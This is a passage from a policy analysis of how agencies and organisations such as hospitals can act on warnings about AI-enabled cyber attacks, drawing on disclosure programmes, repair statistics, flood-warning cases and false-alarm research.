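The German experiment supports some compulsion, since mentioning fines raised the share of repairs from 30% to 50%. A legal duty could also get organisations like the software firm to act. Its customers would bear most of the harm if attackers reached its update system, so advice alone is unlikely to persuade the firm to spend money on protecting them.

Orders can also waste money. In the earlier cost-loss example of 1,000 organisations, the £200,000 protection package is worth buying when the risk is above 4%. These are the savings compared with doing nothing, assuming a random half of the organisations follow the advice.

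| Policy | Saving |
|---|---|
| Order all 1,000 to buy the package | £35 million |
| Advise the 400 with a risk of 5% or more, and half of them buy it | £62 million |
| Order only those 400 to buy it | £125 million |

Ordering every organisation to act does worst because 600 of them have a risk of only 1%, and three quarters of what they spend is wasted. Well-targeted advice does better than that order if more than 28% of recipients comply. About half complied after CISA's notices, but most of those repairs probably cost far less than £200,000. An agency therefore has a good case for an order if it can identify the organisations at high risk, and should otherwise mostly advise.

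Box-ticking is another danger. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, many operators fixed one machine and left others open, and an inspector who only counted responses would have passed those operators. A deadline gives a hospital a reason to repair the machines on the inspector's list first, even if a forgotten one is more dangerous. Fines are also awkward to use against public hospitals. Maass and colleagues left public bodies out of their experiment because the fines did not apply to them, and where fines do apply, the money comes out of patient care.

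Orders can also become outdated. Suppose a regulator had exempted networks with standard automated defences in April 2026, because no AI model had yet beaten them in AISI's tests. By November the exemption would have covered networks like the one that GPT-6.2 Astra took over in every run. Repealing an order usually takes longer than correcting a blog post. A regulator could instead require things that won't go out of date, such as a named contact who must answer a notice about a flawed machine within three days, with either a repair or a reason for the delay. The agency could then update the technical advice as often as it liked.

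Some internet providers can go further and cut a flawed system off until its owner repairs it. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied this as a response to disappointing repair rates. Disconnection guarantees the owner's attention, but providers shouldn't do it to a hospital whose doctors need the connection.

### Too many senders

In the week of Kendall's letter, the head of the NCSC published his own letter in the *Financial Times* and the agency put out two blog posts, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Banks also had the financial regulators' statement to read that spring, and an international company might have received alerts from Singapore, Australia and the United States.

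Kendall wrote in her letter that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, while AISI's February estimate for cyber tasks was 4.7 months. She may have rounded the figure or had a newer one. Over a year, the first rate implies eightfold growth and the second sixfold, a difference too small to change what a hospital should do. Conflicting advice on what to do first would be more serious, and the Australian government and the Five Eyes agencies came close to giving it on whether security basics should come before AI defences.

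In Switzerland, public and private weather services issue separate warnings for the same storm. After a severe rainfall, Weyrich ran an online experiment to test how people respond when such warnings are inconsistent. Participants saw pairs of warnings that differed to varying degrees in their text and visual presentation. They judged inconsistent pairs to be of lower quality and were less willing to protect themselves, and their response weakened as the inconsistency grew. He recommends that the services cooperate and, if they don't, that policymakers decide who is responsible for what.

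His experiment compared pairs of warnings with other pairs, so it doesn't show that one warning is better than two that agree. A second sender might well make a sceptical board take the first more seriously. The participants were members of the public choosing what to do about rain. Conflicting alerts could do more damage in a hospital, because a manager who doesn't want to spend money can quote whichever one suits him.

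#### Whether joint statements help

Agencies that issue a joint statement do not contradict each other on the day they publish it. But every agency has to accept every sentence, which favours general wording. The Five Eyes statement is an example, and even its message did not stay consistent for long, because the Australian summary left out the stronger claim about timing.

The British financial regulators handled this better. They brought existing messages together and sent firms to the NCSC for technical guidance, so they didn't issue a second, slightly different list of repairs. Other senders could divide the work in the same way. The national cyber agency would describe the hazard once, with its probability and date, and everyone else would quote that text word for word. The body that knows each sector best, such as the health regulator or a health agency for hospitals, would then add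 the advice.

Sector bodies already relay some security information. WaterISAC, which shares such information among American water utilities, passes on what it learns from the new federal clearinghouse for software flaws, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. But every extra go-between can also fail to pass a message on, as the researchers who relied on US-CERT found. An agency that uses one should phone a few of the final recipients to check that the message arrived.

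### Telling a few defenders first

Some warnings would help attackers if everyone received them at once. If an AI model finds a software flaw that nobody else knows about, publishing the flaw could let criminals exploit it before a fix exists. The usual practice is to tell the software's supplier first and everyone else once the fix is ready.

The Heartbleed software flaw showed how little time defenders have after publication. Somebody began scanning for vulnerable servers within 22 hours, and researchers found no earlier attempts in several months of network records. Several makers of operating systems had received no advance notice, which delayed repairs for their users.

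Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied the same idea to a whole AI model. In April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview to about 50 selected organisations so they could search important software for flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. In June, Anthropic announced an expansion to roughly 200 organisations, each of which must meet the company's security criteria (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*).

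By early June, the partners and Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 97 of them, or 6%, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that almost nothing had been fixed and criticised Anthropic for not releasing the details. The figure is low partly because the oldest reports were only about two months old, and it leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products. Still, Anthropic itself named checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the new bottleneck. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the updates to users.

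#### What early notice is worth to the hospital

The hospital was too small to be an obvious partner, but it can still benefit. Suppose a partner finds a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software and tells the supplier, which releases an update 30 days later. Attackers study the update and develop a working attack by the next day. The hospital takes 30 days to install the update, so it is exposed for 29 days. If the partner had published the flaw at once, attackers would have had a working attack on day 1 and the hospital would have been exposed for 59 days. In this illustrative example, keeping the flaw secret until the update is ready roughly halves the hospital's exposure, even though the hospital gets no early warning.

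The benefit is unequal, because a partner that fixes its systems before publication isn't exposed. A hospital that is slow to fix its systems also gets no benefit if its supplier never makes the repair, which is likely if the product is too old for support. Requiring organisations to meet security criteria is sensible for a dangerous tool, but it excludes many of those with the weakest defences.

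Admitting more organisations would be fairer but would make leaks more likely. If each partner independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking a given secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. Telling each partner only about flaws in software it makes or maintains can limit this risk.

Secrecy also becomes less useful as attackers get better models, because they can find the same flaws themselves. A head start of a few months helps a supplier that can write an update in weeks, but it is too short for the hospital, which needs nine months to replace its product. Any agency that knows an old product is full of flaws should therefore tell its users to start replacing it, without waiting for the details to become public.

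### The American clearinghouse

The US government has tried to organise this kind of early notice on a larger scale. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators as voluntary participants. The clearinghouse is meant to keep organisations from duplicating scans, find and confirm flaws, and decide which to fix first (Federal Register, 2026). The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

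The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to collect and rank flaws. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it sits in the Treasury, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. It coordinates repairs but can't order them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that, at the launch, officials had not explained who would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

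*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in August that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. In September, the law firm Wiley argued similarly in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that no organisation can investigate every flaw, and that ranking them could keep security teams from being overwhelmed by updates. Both are judgements about what Gold Eagle could do. The government has announced Gold Eagle's activity, but a count of flaws repaired sooner because of it would be much better evidence of whether it helps.

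Gold Eagle depends on companies sharing what they find, and they have reasons not to. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank disclosing its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The power to punish makes organisations take warnings seriously, but it also makes them reluctant to supply the information needed for later warnings. A promise not to use these reports for enforcement would help, if firms believed it.

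A store of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported that members of Congress questioned financial regulators about cyber security on 1 December, after a breach of a Treasury system. Whether or not the breach reached Gold Eagle, it shows the danger of keeping such a collection in one place. The clearinghouse could limit the damage from a breach by deleting a flaw's technical details once a supplier has confirmed it.

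Supporters of Gold Eagle quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* hope it will level the playing field between large and small organisations. A few days' notice of the repair would help a small hospital more than access to secret reports, which its four IT staff could hardly use. A health agency could send a message such as "Your remote-access supplier will release an urgent update on Tuesday, so keep a technician free that day." Attackers would learn which product to look at, but not where the flaw was. In the example above, a hospital that installed the update within three days would be exposed for two days instead of 29.

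## Getting organisations ready to act before the warning comes

The hospital's head of IT may be unable to act even if the health agency phones to name the system that needs repair and she believes the warning. She might have nobody free to do the work, no authority to disconnect a system that doctors use, or no money until the next budget. Solving these problems after the call uses up the time that the warning was meant to give her.

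### Indifference or overload

The 2026 edition of a yearly data breach study by the telecoms company Verizon shows how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in the KEV catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. These are the main results, as reported in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

| | Year before | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed flaws that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
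| Median time to fix a flaw completely | 32 days | 43 days |
| Listed flaws that the median organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |

The study covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, so it shows the condition organisations were in shortly before the alerts of 2026 began. It can't show whether anyone heeded those alerts, or how much work AI-assisted searches for flaws have added since October 2025.

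These figures may reflect managers who don't care or staff who can't keep up. An agency needs to know which, because more alarming warnings might move indifferent managers but would only add to an overloaded team's backlog.

The typical organisation seems to have completely fixed about as many flaws as before, even though its load grew by nearly half. Both 38% of 11 flaws and 26% of 16 flaws come to about four, though this calculation is rough because it multiplies an overall share by a median. If managers had lost interest, the number of repairs should have fallen.

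Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* describes in more detail the repair records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Qualys counts a flaw separately on each machine that has it. By that count, the number of flaws to repair rose by 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million. The share still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% to 35%. Organisations therefore repaired about 343 million within four weeks, up from about 216 million. The median time from finding a flaw on a machine to fixing it stayed at nine days.

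Qualys sells automated repair, so it benefits from showing that people can't keep up. It may also have scanned more machines than the year before, which would raise both totals without anyone working harder. Even so, indifference is a poor explanation for a 59% rise in repairs. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, and *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, likewise describes a workload that has outgrown the capacity to deal with it.

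Dataminr's *What the 2026 Verizon DBIR Is Really Telling CISOs* disagrees, attributing the decline to poor prioritisation rather than a lack of capacity. Dataminr has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells alerts that help customers choose what to fix, but some evidence supports it. Abbasi found that a minority of organisations consistently did better than others with the same public information because they started on the most likely targets before CISA listed them. However, the KEV catalogue is also a list of priorities, and organisations completely fixed only a quarter of what was on it. The figures fit overload better than indifference, but they are totals and medians, and some of the 13,000 organisations may well be indifferent.

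### Money without a decision

A bigger budget doesn't necessarily help an organisation prepare. In August 2026, Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* reported that security leaders at many large companies had new money and their boards' support but couldn't decide what to do first. They were weighing attack simulations, tools for finding flaws, hired hackers and rewards for outsiders who report problems. Some were still working out what counted as an AI risk while new models kept appearing.

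Every source Axios named works for a security company (Darktrace, Armadin, Palo Alto Networks or Horizon3.ai). They talk to many security leaders, but they also want those leaders to stop hesitating and buy something. None of them gave a count. The head of Horizon3.ai advised companies to start with the basics, and he included the security assessments his company sells among them.

In AICD's *How AI is forcing boards to rethink cyber readiness*, Rigotti, who has no security product to sell, gives a similar account of Australian boards. He says he can't think of a director who is ignoring cyber security, but worries that boards are preparing for the wrong thing. This is also only an impression. If it is right, another alert about how serious the danger is would do little to help these organisations. They need to choose their next step before the alert arrives.

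### Valencia, 29 October 2024

A flood in Spain shows how differently organisations can respond to the same forecast. It killed 233 people (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026, *Dos años de la DANA*). The warnings and river flows below come from a chronology by Spain's environment ministry (MITECO, 2024).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| The day before | The University of Valencia suspends classes |
| 07:36 | The weather agency issues a red warning, its highest, for the province's south coast |
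| 09:43 | It extends the red warning to the north coast and interior, until 18:00 |
| 12:07 | The river authority reports a flow of 264 cubic metres a second in the Poyo ravine |
| 14:00 | The Polytechnic University stops teaching |
| 16:13 | The river authority reports that the flow has fallen to 29 |
| 18:43 | It reports a flow of 1,686, and rising |
| 20:11 | The regional government sends an alert to people's phones |

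The ministry's chronology is one side's account, because the ministry oversees the weather agency and the river authority and was in dispute with the regional government over who was to blame. The news outlet DW (2024) reports the same order of events, with a red alert in the morning and no regional body to coordinate the emergency services until the early evening.

#### Why the universities acted

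The University of Valencia already had an emergency committee and a scale of emergency levels. On the morning of the flood, it declared level 3 (high risk) and suspended all its activities, according to CCOO UV's *Declaración de la Sección Sindical de Comisiones Obreras de la UV*. The union branch says these measures helped save lives.

A notice that the Universitat de València (2025) issued a year later shows how the scale works. It runs from 0 to 4. The committee proposes a level, the rector declares it, and the notice explains what changes for teaching, research, office work and sport. That day was level 2, so staff were to work from home where possible while buildings stayed open. The Polytechnic also had a response ready that morning and followed a "level 3 protocol", though it kept its buildings open, according to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Level 3 weather alert* (2024).

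#### Why some employers carried on

Other employers stayed open. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spain* (2024) collects allegations against five companies, with their replies. The supermarket chain Mercadona allegedly kept making deliveries after the red warning, and a helicopter had to rescue one of its drivers. Mercadona replied that all its employees were well, but did not directly address the report about the driver. The delivery companies Glovo and Uber Eats said they had shut down where it was dangerous. Workers at the clothing company Inditex complained that they had not known about the danger because they were not allowed to use their phones during shifts. Inditex did not reply. By mid-November, labour inspectors had opened 80 cases against firms that required staff to come in during weather alerts, according to the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social (2024).

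Spain already had a rule requiring employers to act on weather warnings. According to a union's summary of a 2023 decree, quoted in El Periódico de Ceuta's *CC.OO. exige investigación exhaustiva sobre empresas y riesgos meteorológicos*, employers must ban certain tasks when the weather agency issues an orange or red warning, or stop work altogether if they can't guarantee safety. The decree set a clear threshold, but each employer still had to judge whether its staff were safe, on a busy morning with sales at stake.

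Besides planning, the two groups differ in how easily they can close. A university loses little by cancelling a day's teaching, while a supermarket loses its takings and a hospital can't close at all. Nobody knows how many students would have been on the flooded roads if classes had gone ahead.

#### Waiting for better evidence

The flow in the Poyo ravine fell by almost 90% between 11:40 and 15:50, which would have reassured anyone waiting for higher flow before acting on the forecast. It then rose nearly sixtyfold in less than three hours. The ministry's chronology has no flow report for the ravine between 16:13 and 18:43, though it records several alerts about heavy rain there.

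Rodríguez Corchado reports that the courts are still investigating why the phone alert came when many towns were already under water, and who should be held responsible. Carlos Mazón, who was regional president at the time, gave the court his first account in September 2026. *Mazón se estrena ante la jueza de la dana* (Pitarch, 2026) reports that he distanced himself from the management of the emergency before 20:00 and denied any causal link to the 41 deaths after that hour. If that count is right, about four in five of the victims had died before the alert reached phones.

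### Fixing the decision in advance

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a given action without a new debate. Humanitarian agencies use triggers in forecast-based finance, which pays for help before a disaster. Aid agencies traditionally appeal for money once people have lost their homes. Under a forecast-based scheme, they settle four things while there is no emergency:

- the forecast that counts, including its source, the place, the probability and the lead time
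- the action, such as sending cash to families on a flood plain
- the money, which is already in a fund and needs no new appeal
- the person who checks the forecast against the threshold and gives the order.

In July 2020, the United Nations used such a scheme on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. A forecast about ten days ahead triggered preparations. A second, about five days ahead, confirmed the danger and triggered the release of roughly $5 million, part of which went to families as cash. Ashley Pople and colleagues later compared families who received the cash with similar families who did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and three months later they were still eating better and had lost fewer belongings. The study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

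This is decent evidence that early money helps poor households, but it doesn't directly show that triggers help organisations. River forecasters can also test a threshold against decades of past floods, which nobody can do for AI capability. The order of the work does carry over to AI, though. People argue about the cost while they have time, so that when time is short they only have to check a condition.

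Valencia's schools have since adopted something similar. Head teachers in two districts agreed with the city that schools would stay open but hold no lessons during an orange rain warning, according to El Cronista's *Cierran 35 colegios y dos universidades públicas por riesgo de inundación*. In December 2025, the city's emergency centre met at six on a Sunday evening after the weather agency issued an orange warning for the next morning. It suspended classes in flood-prone areas under its civil protection protocol, Valencia Secreta (2025) reported. Officials still met, but they had a protocol to apply, and parents had the evening to make arrangements.

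### Acting in vain

Humanitarian agencies say they have "acted in vain" when they respond to a forecast and the disaster doesn't come. When Valencia had another red warning in September 2025, 243 local councils this time closed their schools, and more than half a million pupils missed lessons, according to TerraDaily. The rain caused local flooding and a ravine overflowed, but nobody reported injuries, according to RTÉ's *Schools, parks closed as heavy rains lash eastern Spain* (2025). Nobody can say whether the councils acted in vain or kept children away from the water.

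The authorities had also sent a phone alert 12 hours before the expected danger. The Olive Press (2025) reported that experts criticised the authorities for using such alerts too often for forecast risks, saying this made the alerts less effective. Eleven months earlier, people had blamed the regional government for alerting them too late.

Forecast-based schemes budget for wasted action as a running cost. If an agency acts whenever a flood is 50% likely, and its forecasts are calibrated, half of its actions will be in vain. At $5 million per action, it spends an average of $10 million for every flood that arrives, so its fund has to cover the false alarms as well as the floods. Two-stage triggers reduce the waste, since a false alarm at the first stage wastes only some preparation. Many schemes also let the agency stop if the forecast risk falls before it has spent the money.

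An organisation that doesn't budget for precautions that turn out to be unnecessary is likely to punish whoever ordered them. If a hospital's head of IT disconnects remote access for a weekend and no attack comes, the finance director may see a needless expense, and the head of IT will hesitate next time. If the board has set aside money for three such weekends a year, the shutdown is a planned expense.

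### A trigger table for the hospital

Suppose the hospital's board has approved the £200,000 for a second login check and night-time monitoring, which should be in place by mid-April. It hasn't found the £400,000 to replace the old remote-access system, but it could still agree now on what to do when the danger grows. The table uses illustrative figures and covers three kinds of news: what a closed model can do, what anyone can download, and what attackers are doing.

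| News | Action | Who may order it | Cost | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government tester reports that a model took over a test network with a security team on duty, in at least one run | Ask the monitoring company to show that it can spot such an attack; rehearse a day without computers | Head of IT | £5,000 | Four weeks |
| A government tester reports that an open-weight model took over a hardened test network, in at least one run | Accept remote logins only from approved addresses; order the replacement system | Finance director, from money the board has reserved | £400,000 | Three days for the addresses, two weeks for the order |
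| The national cyber agency or health regulator reports that attackers are using AI agents against hospitals | Disconnect remote access for everyone except on-call doctors; check for intruders | Duty manager, at any hour | £10,000 a week | Four hours; ends after two weeks unless the chief executive extends it |

The first row is included because the package relies on people watching the network, so a result of that kind would mean that the hospital's new protection may be weaker than it thought.

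The news in the second row would raise the hospital's risk to 6%. The replacement would prevent at least 38% more of the £10 million loss than the package does, which is worth about £228,000 in the first year of such attacks. The hospital might keep the system for ten years, so £400,000 is a reasonable price. But the work takes nine months, so the row also includes a restriction that technicians can set up in three days. The hospital should get quotes for the replacement now, or it won't be able to place an order within two weeks.

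The third row will probably produce the most wasted effort. Two weeks of disconnection cost £20,000. If disconnecting would halve a £10 million loss, the cost-loss rule makes it worthwhile whenever the chance of a successful attack in those two weeks is above 0.4%. Once criminals have the capability, the hospital's average two-week risk is about 0.3%. Staying disconnected all year would cost slightly more than it saves, but disconnecting while attacks on hospitals are under way would almost certainly be worth it. If the board expects three such reports a year, it should budget £60,000 a year for them.

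Staff also need time to act on the table. Verizon's figures suggest that most IT teams have none to spare, and a four-person team with every hour booked can't meet a four-hour limit. Keeping one person free for one day a week would take 5% of the team's time. That person could also check the testers' and agencies' announcements, since a trigger is useless if nobody notices the news. For software flaws, the hospital can use CISA's deadlines instead of writing its own table.

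Fixed triggers can miss a real threat or prompt action that isn't needed. If criminals used a stolen account on a closed model, the second row would never apply, though the third would. Or a tester might publish a result on a range that turns out to have been much too easy. The chief executive should therefore be able to stop any action, as long as she writes down why. This leaves some room for judgement but makes acting the default. The table should also expire, for instance on 30 June 2027 along with the warning.

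### What boards should ask

Only the board can reserve the money and delegate the authority. On 5 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published guidance for boards on frontier AI, written with the Australian Institute of Company Directors. The guidance gives directors four main questions to discuss with management. The answers and decisions below are invented for the hospital.

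| Question | The hospital's answer | What the board could decide |
|---|---|---|
| How vulnerable are we to AI-enabled attacks? | The risk is about 5%, mostly because of the old remote-access system | Whether to go on accepting a risk it accepted when attackers were weaker |
| Where could minor weaknesses combine into a major incident? | One shared password links the booking system to patient records | To have the password replaced this month |
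| Do we have control over the security basics? | Updates take 30 days, and nobody has a plan for replacing the old system | To reserve £400,000 and approve the trigger table |
| Can we keep running during a serious incident? | No ward has practised working on paper | To hold a rehearsal before the winter flu season ends |

Each of these comes with more detailed questions. Directors should ask which assumptions behind their risk assessments AI might have overturned, whether the organisation is putting off repairs because a weakness seems minor, and how much they know about the security of their suppliers' own suppliers. The question about minor weaknesses is a good one because the agency warns that AI models can chain several small flaws into a serious break-in. An IT team that fixes the most severe flaws first may never reach the small ones.

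The board guidance also sorts actions by urgency, as the agency's July guidance did. Reducing exposure and fixing flaws come first, followed by replacing old systems and preparing for incidents. Using AI for defence is only a medium-term priority, which would help a security leader who can't decide what to buy. AICD (2026) accepts that smaller organisations and non-profits may not be able to follow every step, and advises them to act according to their circumstances. This is realistic, but it leaves the organisations with the fewest staff to make the hardest choices.

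Directors could discuss all these questions and still leave the hospital unable to act quickly. The agency wants them to ask whether the organisation could detect and respond to attacks that take hours instead of days, but none of its questions covers who may order the response. The hospital's board could also ask who may disconnect remote access at three on a Sunday morning without further approval. If management can't name that person and a deputy, nobody will carry out the action in the third row of the trigger table in time.

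## Repeating, revising and ending warnings without wearing people out

Suppose the national cyber agency reports in March 2027 that attackers are using AI agents against hospitals. One hospital's duty manager follows the trigger table and disconnects remote access within four hours. No attack comes, and the doctors complain. The agency issues a second report in May and a third in July, and by then the manager hesitates. Her colleagues would probably call this warning fatigue, a term people use for at least four problems that each need a different remedy.

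| Problem | What has happened | What the manager might think | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cry-wolf effect | Earlier warnings came to nothing | "They were wrong last time" | Explain what happened after each warning, and give probabilities |
| Tiredness from a long alert | Staff have kept up emergency measures for months | "We can't go on like this" | Share out the work, and decide which measures to keep and which to stop |
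| Overload | More alerts arrive than anyone can act on | "Which of these matters?" | Send fewer alerts, and only to organisations they concern |
| Boredom | The same advice arrives again | "I've read this" | Write when something changes, and begin with the change |

Remedies for warning fatigue can conflict. An agency that explains every false alarm sends an overloaded IT team another message. If it rewords old advice to keep readers interested, they have to check whether anything has changed. The agency would do well to phone a few recipients and find out whether their problem is too many messages, lost trust after false alarms or boredom with repeated advice.

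### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

Most of the evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings with no tornado). Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. However, casualty records don't show whether anyone ignored a warning.

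Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a severe storm what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. Ten more percentage points of false alarms multiplied the odds of acting by about 0.82, so if half the people in one county acted, about 45% would act in a county with ten more points. The effect on taking shelter was stronger, multiplying the odds by about 0.61. Having no family emergency plan reduced the odds of acting as much as almost 40 extra percentage points of false alarms did. Families who make plans may be more careful in general, but the comparison suggests that preparing people to receive warnings could matter more than avoiding a few false alarms.

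False alarms may change how people respond to warnings by reducing their trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed people about their local tornado warnings and asked how they would respond to a hypothetical one. Those who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves. False alarms and missed tornadoes were both linked to lower trust.

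Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found almost the opposite in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which analysed surveys of more than 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states. On average, respondents estimated that 39% of tornado warnings were false alarms, when the true figure in their counties was nearly 90%. Neither the true figure nor the number of warnings their county had received predicted whether they had acted during a past tornado. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted.

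The study doesn't show that false alarms encourage people to act. Those who thought warnings more accurate were also more likely to have acted, so perhaps people who pay attention to tornadoes gave higher answers to both questions. False alarms were also so common almost everywhere in the region that their effect was harder to detect. But Lim and colleagues also asked how people feel after a false alarm, and the answers were reassuring. People reported much more relief and gratitude than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, though 44% said they would be more critical of it.

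Newer studies also disagree about whether people who think false alarms are common are less likely to act on warnings. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* used a survey of 419 residents of Chiba, Japan, after a tropical storm in 2023. After adjustment for other differences between respondents, those who had thought false alarms were common were no less likely to protect themselves. But in another Japanese survey about river floods, people who thought warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate.

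Trainor and colleagues found that people responded less where false alarms were more common but had little idea how common they were, which makes the evidence for a cry-wolf effect harder to interpret. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10. People may learn from experience without being able to put a number on it. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to act, which could also explain part of the difference in deaths.

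The cry-wolf effect probably exists in some places, but it is neither universal nor strong enough to justify holding back a warning that is otherwise worth sending. This conclusion rests on studies of households. In one of the few studies of organisations, *Identification of Warning Fatigue and Its Impact on Municipal Preparedness in Norway*, Bauer, Jahr Hegdahl and Berthling (2025) planned to compare how many weather warnings each municipality had received with how well it had prepared, but they reported only what they expected to find.

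#### Whether a near miss counts

American forecasters count a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period, even if one lands just outside. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, for example because a spotter was mistaken or the authorities had lied. Only about 2% said false alarms don't exist. Many people would therefore count near misses as false alarms, but a large share of them wouldn't blame the forecaster.

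In the Japanese river survey, most people counted a warning as correct if the river reached a dangerous level, even if it did not overflow. A hazard can also arrive as forecast and do little damage in a particular place. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* (2026) describes a storm in which a buoy recorded a wave of around 10 metres. Coastal flooding also depended on the tide and the shape of the shore and seabed, so conditions could differ greatly from place to place.

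Near misses are harder to see in cyber security. Everyone can see a river reach the top of its bank, but the hospital's duty manager may never learn that attackers tried the login page and gave up. The agency could tell her, using what hospitals and monitoring companies report. A note after the March disconnection might read, with invented figures:

> On 3 March we warned 200 hospitals about attacks on old remote-access systems. Attackers tried to log in at 31 of them and took control of two. You can now reconnect, but accept logins only from approved addresses.

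The manager would see the two weeks offline as a lucky escape if her hospital was one of the 31, and otherwise would at least know that the agency had a reason to warn her. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) likewise concludes that openness can reduce scepticism about the message and the sender.

#### An experiment with the false-alarm rate

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, avoided the problem of differences between places by setting the false-alarm rate themselves. They used another version of the road-salting game and analysed results from 354 students. Salting cost $1,000 a night and a freezing night without salt cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised each group to salt at a different threshold, and some students also saw the probability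 of freezing.

| Computer advised salting at or above | False alarms among its warnings | Average expected cost per night, advice only | Average expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% made no reliable difference to the students' decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice. Keeping the threshold at 20% and also telling students the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice. Roulston and Smith's model favours a higher threshold when people tolerate few false alarms, but in this experiment giving the probability worked better than raising the threshold. A 40% threshold produced the fewest false alarms, but the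 computer gave no warning on 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students were less inclined to follow its advice.

The false-alarm rates only ranged from 53% to 68%, whereas a warning of a 5% risk is a false alarm for 19 hospitals in 20. LeClerc's other work showed that a percentage on its own may also discourage people from protecting themselves against a rare disaster. The hospital's warning should therefore keep its 4% threshold for action next to the 5% risk, and say that most recipients won't suffer an attack.

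American tornado forecasters raised their threshold for issuing warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters became more likely to miss tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But his 2009 study with Sutter found that false alarms and lead time had about equal effects on casualties, so forecasters could not save lives simply by improving one at the expense of the other.

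### Alerts that last for months

During Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a phone app told civilians when to take shelter. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) examined how people moved after more than 3,000 of these alerts. The location data came from 17 million mobile devices, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine*. People moved quickly after an alert, but this reaction weakened over time. According to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023), the public's response and the government's communications prevented up to 45% of casualties in the first few months.

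The decline shows that people can respond less to alerts even when the danger is deadly. It doesn't show which kind of fatigue was responsible, since Ukrainians faced a long war, frequent alerts and many alerts with no strike nearby. Some may also have learned, correctly or not, which alerts they could ignore.

In *Warning Fatigue*, Mackie (2013) argued that researchers who called warning fatigue a myth had mostly studied hazards that strike soon after the warning. AI warnings have more in common with Australian bushfire warnings, which come every year although a major disaster happens only once every ten or twenty years. Mackie interviewed residents of fire-prone areas, developed a questionnaire covering trust, over-warning, false alarms, scepticism and helplessness, and used it over the 2011–12 fire season.

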